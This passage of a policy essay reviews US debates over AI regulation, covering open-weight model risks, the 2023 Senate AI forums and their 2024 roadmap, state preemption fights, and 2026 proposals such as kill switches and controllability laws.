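OpenAI put Altman's middle position into practice in August 2025, when it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but OpenAI considered this acceptable.

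This is a much better test than Harris's, since it compares the altered model with what people can already use. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and even an outsider making the same comparison could miss the cumulative risk, because each new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next. If 20 successive releases each added 0.02 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each increase would look negligible, but together they would add 0.4 points. Companies in the race that Harris described have little reason to track that total.

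The US government has more power over closed models than over open ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer can't switch off weights that people have already downloaded. This supports Harris's fear about a dangerous model, but also Zuckerberg's point about access, because customers who had done nothing wrong suddenly lost access to the models.

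The White House has nevertheless been more lenient with open-weight models. After an executive order of 2 June 2026 on catastrophic AI risks, officials drew up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the plan, that it would exempt open-weight models. These models were less capable than the best American closed ones, which is some reason to vet them less urgently. But an exemption based on openness rather than ability would still apply if an open model caught up.

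Washington hasn't settled on how much it values open-weight models either. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House left them off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. But lawmakers in Congress have advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

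The concern about China has largely displaced the one Harris raised. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that no American open model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. The committees fear that American businesses will come to depend on these models, as rural phone companies once depended on cheap Huawei equipment, and that ordinary tests may miss flaws in how the models behave.

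Zuckerberg's warning that another country might set the standard therefore looks more credible than it did in 2023, although Meta's open releases didn't prevent that outcome. The spread of Chinese models also weakens the case for restricting only American models, since an attacker could download a Chinese one instead.

If Congress required developers to get a licence before publishing weights, it might also have to defend the law in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

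## Did the forum lead to legislation?

The forum did not lead directly to legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and the narrower AI laws it had passed were at best weakly connected to the nine forums. The forums' main product was a policy report, published in May 2024, in which the four hosts mostly asked Senate committees to consider legislating.

Expectations had been higher in September 2023, when Harris was hopeful and Schumer talked of legislation within months. At the last forum, on 6 December, Schumer was still promising "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation" (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023’s most pleasant surprise*), though he called the task "exceedingly ambitious". Senator Josh Hawley had dismissed the forums from the start. He thought "the whole framework is wrong" because companies that build AI would have too much influence over its regulation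 (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*).

### The argument over closed doors

Hawley called the first forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and was disappointed that it wasn't a public hearing. Elizabeth Warren said she didn't understand why the Senate had barred the press, and told reporters that the technology companies were getting special treatment. The complaints about secrecy and special treatment are separate, because the executives would have had the same access to senators even if the forum had been televised.

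Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had objected to the secrecy in June 2023, before the first forum. With the youth group Encode Justice, they wrote to Schumer supporting his search for a bipartisan law but asking him to open future meetings to the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings although its subject was national security. But the Commission also interviewed many witnesses in private, so its example supports using both public and private meetings. Schumer could reply that the Senate used both, since its committees held public hearings on AI in the same months.

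Still, secrecy had a cost. With a transcript, nobody would have to piece together the quarrel over Llama 2 from conflicting anonymous recollections.

The best defence of the format comes from Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, though he was describing only the seventh forum, where he was a guest speaker. He told Lazzaro that the senators asked well-informed questions and that nobody was trying to score partisan points for television. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes, which may matter more than what the senators learned, because staff do much of the drafting of bills.

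The complaint that industry dominated was fair about the first forum but much less so about those that followed. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, lists the participants. About two-thirds of the people at the first forum worked for companies or trade associations, or had once run a large company. Business and investors made up about two-fifths of the second forum, a quarter of the third, half of the fourth and a quarter of the fifth. The third forum, on the workforce, had five union officials and only four people from companies.

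Better balance and continued privacy seem to have helped the senators agree on a good deal. Todd Young, one of the hosts, said before the seventh forum that he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little they disagreed about the role of government and the protection of workers. If he was right, the format worked as its defenders hoped. But senators can agree in private that workers need protection without deciding who will pay for it, which they would have to do to write a bill.

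Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure to legislate, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. But public ignorance of the issue can't have been the main obstacle by the November 2026 midterms. In NBC's exit poll, which Hickok and Rotenberg cite themselves, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, yet Congress had gone into that election without passing a safety law.

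### What the senators recommended

The eight later forums ran from 24 October to 6 December 2023. They covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and medicine, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, the risks of advanced AI, and national security. Lazzaro counts 165 guests across the series.

The four hosts introduced a modest bill, S. 3050, in October 2023, when only the first forum had taken place. Its provisions included a study of gaps in the regulation of AI in finance and a programme to pay outside researchers to find flaws in AI models used by the Defense Department. The bill did not pass, but Congress put a similar programme for the Defense Department into the annual defence act that December. The timing makes it unlikely that the forums had much to do with either measure. Seven months after introducing the bill, the hosts were still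 recommending the financial study to their colleagues.

The senators' most definite recommendation in the roadmap was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. They also asked for emergency funding to reach that level sooner. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had published its final report in 2021, before the forums began. The forums may have persuaded the senators to endorse the figure.

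The senators were much less definite about rules for companies:

| Subject | What the working group recommended |
|---|---|
| Spending | At least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI |
| Personal data | A "strong comprehensive" federal privacy law |
| Liability for harm | Committees should consider whether new standards are needed |
| Testing before release | Committees should work out when it ought to be compulsory |
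| Exports of powerful AI systems | Committees should work out when, if ever, to control them |
| Artificial general intelligence | Committees should define it better and assess its likelihood and risks |

The privacy recommendation is an exception, since the senators backed a law outright and listed what it should cover, including consent and data brokers. Harris had recommended liability to slow the race between companies, but the senators only asked whether there was "a need" for more of it.

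The senators also encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. If Harris is right about the race to release, companies will find this advice hard to follow. Industry standards are also a weak limit if the industry writes them. The senators were asking companies to be careful while committees considered whether to appoint the referee Harris had asked for.

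Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the hosts emphasised new funding and wrote little about guardrails. This is slightly too harsh. Some of the money was for testing AI and for the government's AI Safety Institute, and the senators discussed risks at some length. They also wanted committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, which is a sensible way to regulate models that differ greatly in ability. But they didn't commit to any particular rule.

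Later events have supported their other complaint, that data centres appear only once. The senators suggested that a federal agency include data centres' energy use in its voluntary surveys. In 2026, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

The forums' hosts had promised from the beginning to leave the drafting to committees, so they can't be blamed for publishing a report instead of a bill. But they had also justified the forums by pointing out that AI doesn't fit under any single committee. They then handed dozens of questions back to the committees, which left that problem unsolved. They urged the committees to work closely together and agree on definitions, but proposed no new body to make them do it.

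### What became law

According to Hickok and Rotenberg, bills to protect elections from deceptive AI, require transparency in political advertising, set safeguards for high-risk systems and protect personal data all failed while Schumer was majority leader, despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, after Chuck Schumer's party had lost its Senate majority. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate.

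The hosts had supported considering a law of this kind in their roadmap, so the forums may have helped a little. But the law would probably have passed anyway, because the victims were easy to identify, many states already had similar laws, and nobody had to settle how dangerous advanced AI might become. The annual defence acts have also included AI provisions, but they already did before 2023.

President Joe Biden acted sooner than Congress. On 30 October 2023, between the second and third forums, he signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House had been preparing the order since the summer, so it owed little to Schumer's meetings. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Had it been a statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

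Senators could work on AI legislation without the forums. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal started without Schumer's help. The day before the first forum, they proposed licences for AI developers and a new federal agency to oversee them, according to Confino. Three years later, they were pressing for a vote on a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

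The best argument for the forums is therefore that they helped senators and their staff understand AI better. That is plausible, and it was one of Schumer's stated aims, but nobody appears to have measured whether it happened.

### State laws and the White House

While Congress debated, states passed their own AI laws, and much of the argument in Washington turned to whether federal law should override them. Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty. The danger is that Congress could cancel the state rules without replacing them, or replace them with weaker ones.

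In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies that want uniform national rules still need Congress to pass them.

Later proposals offered something in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft that September went further on safety. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government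 block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

If one accepts Harris's argument about the race, the Senate's bargain is better than it may look, because a power to block releases would bind every company that sells in America. Whether it is worth giving up state laws depends on how readily the government would use that power, since a regulator that never blocked anything would leave the public with less protection than before.

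Trump has sent mixed signals about whether he would sign such a law. His administration favours voluntary vetting of advanced models, and on 14 September 2026 he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He softened in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might accept a light federal law, particularly one that overrode the states, but he seems unlikely to sign a strict one.

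### Another try in Congress

In September 2026, technology executives were asking for regulation, as they had in September 2023, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This time, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also said publicly that they feared their own products might threaten human existence.

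Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of bills, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make AI companies include a "kill switch" that a person could operate. But the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

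The Senate did no better. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the election. Cruz and Klobuchar, who had already got a law on intimate images passed, were also negotiating a safety bill, but Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) found that their talks were at a standstill by the end of September. The two senators could agree on a narrow law against an obvious abuse but not, so far, on what AI companies must do to prevent a disaster. This suggests that the subject itself is a bigger obstacle than a lack of goodwill between the parties.

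Schumer, meanwhile, asked for another closed meeting, a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Secrecy is easier to justify for this briefing than for the 2023 forum, because officials might have to discuss weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

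The Democrats then won both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer, complaining that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

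John Hickenlooper of Colorado had asked both candidates for a first-day plan. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he suggested a select committee on AI and wanted senators to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. A select committee would at least address the weakness in the 2024 roadmap by giving one group of senators the job of following AI continuously. But it could become another place for discussion unless the Senate gave it the power to send bills to the floor.

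Schumer beat Van Hollen for majority leader on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). He will have a second chance to pass the law he promised in 2023. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Schumer would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

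### What Harris and Raskin ask for now

Harris still wants laws, but he and Raskin now put more of their effort into creating public demand for them. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a 2026 episode of their podcast, they asked American listeners to research midterm candidates and demand that they take a position on AI. Harris wanted politicians to keep getting calls until they took one.

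The exit poll suggests that many voters did care, but it combined AI with data centres, so some of them may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills. A Congress elected partly on that issue might pass a law about power prices and do nothing about the race between AI companies.

Harris's examples of progress came mostly from outside Congress. He mentioned bills in nine states to restrict legal personhood for AI, action in 45 states on sexually explicit deepfakes, and foreign bans on social media for children. He was also encouraged by lawsuits against social media companies, which he and Raskin had been discussing since 2013. He said it took 13 years for something that had looked impossible to start happening. This suggests that persistence can work, but Harris also thinks AI is advancing far too quickly to wait that long.

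The Center's policy team published its own "AI Roadmap" alongside the episode, with seven principles to be applied through laws, social norms and product design. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst there, argued that the three reinforce one another, because people who expect safer products demand stronger laws, and laws that make companies accountable lead to safer products.

Harris named some of the laws he wants after films. A "No HAL 9000" law, after the computer that disobeys its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would forbid companies to put AI into sensitive infrastructure unless somebody could verify that it was controllable. This is much more specific than anything in the senators' recommendations on testing, but it would be hard to decide what counts as verification. If lawmakers set a standard that no system could meet, they would in effect ban even AI that protects a power station from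 hackers. A company could meet too low a standard by showing that its model obeyed orders in a few easy tests.

He also wants AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, to have "driver's licenses", and compared an unlicensed one to a car with no number plate. But a number plate identifies a car's owner, while a driving licence shows that somebody has passed a test. Congress could require the equivalent of number plates fairly soon, by making companies register their agents and answer for the damage they do. Licences would need a test of whether an agent is safe, which the senators left to their committees in 2024.
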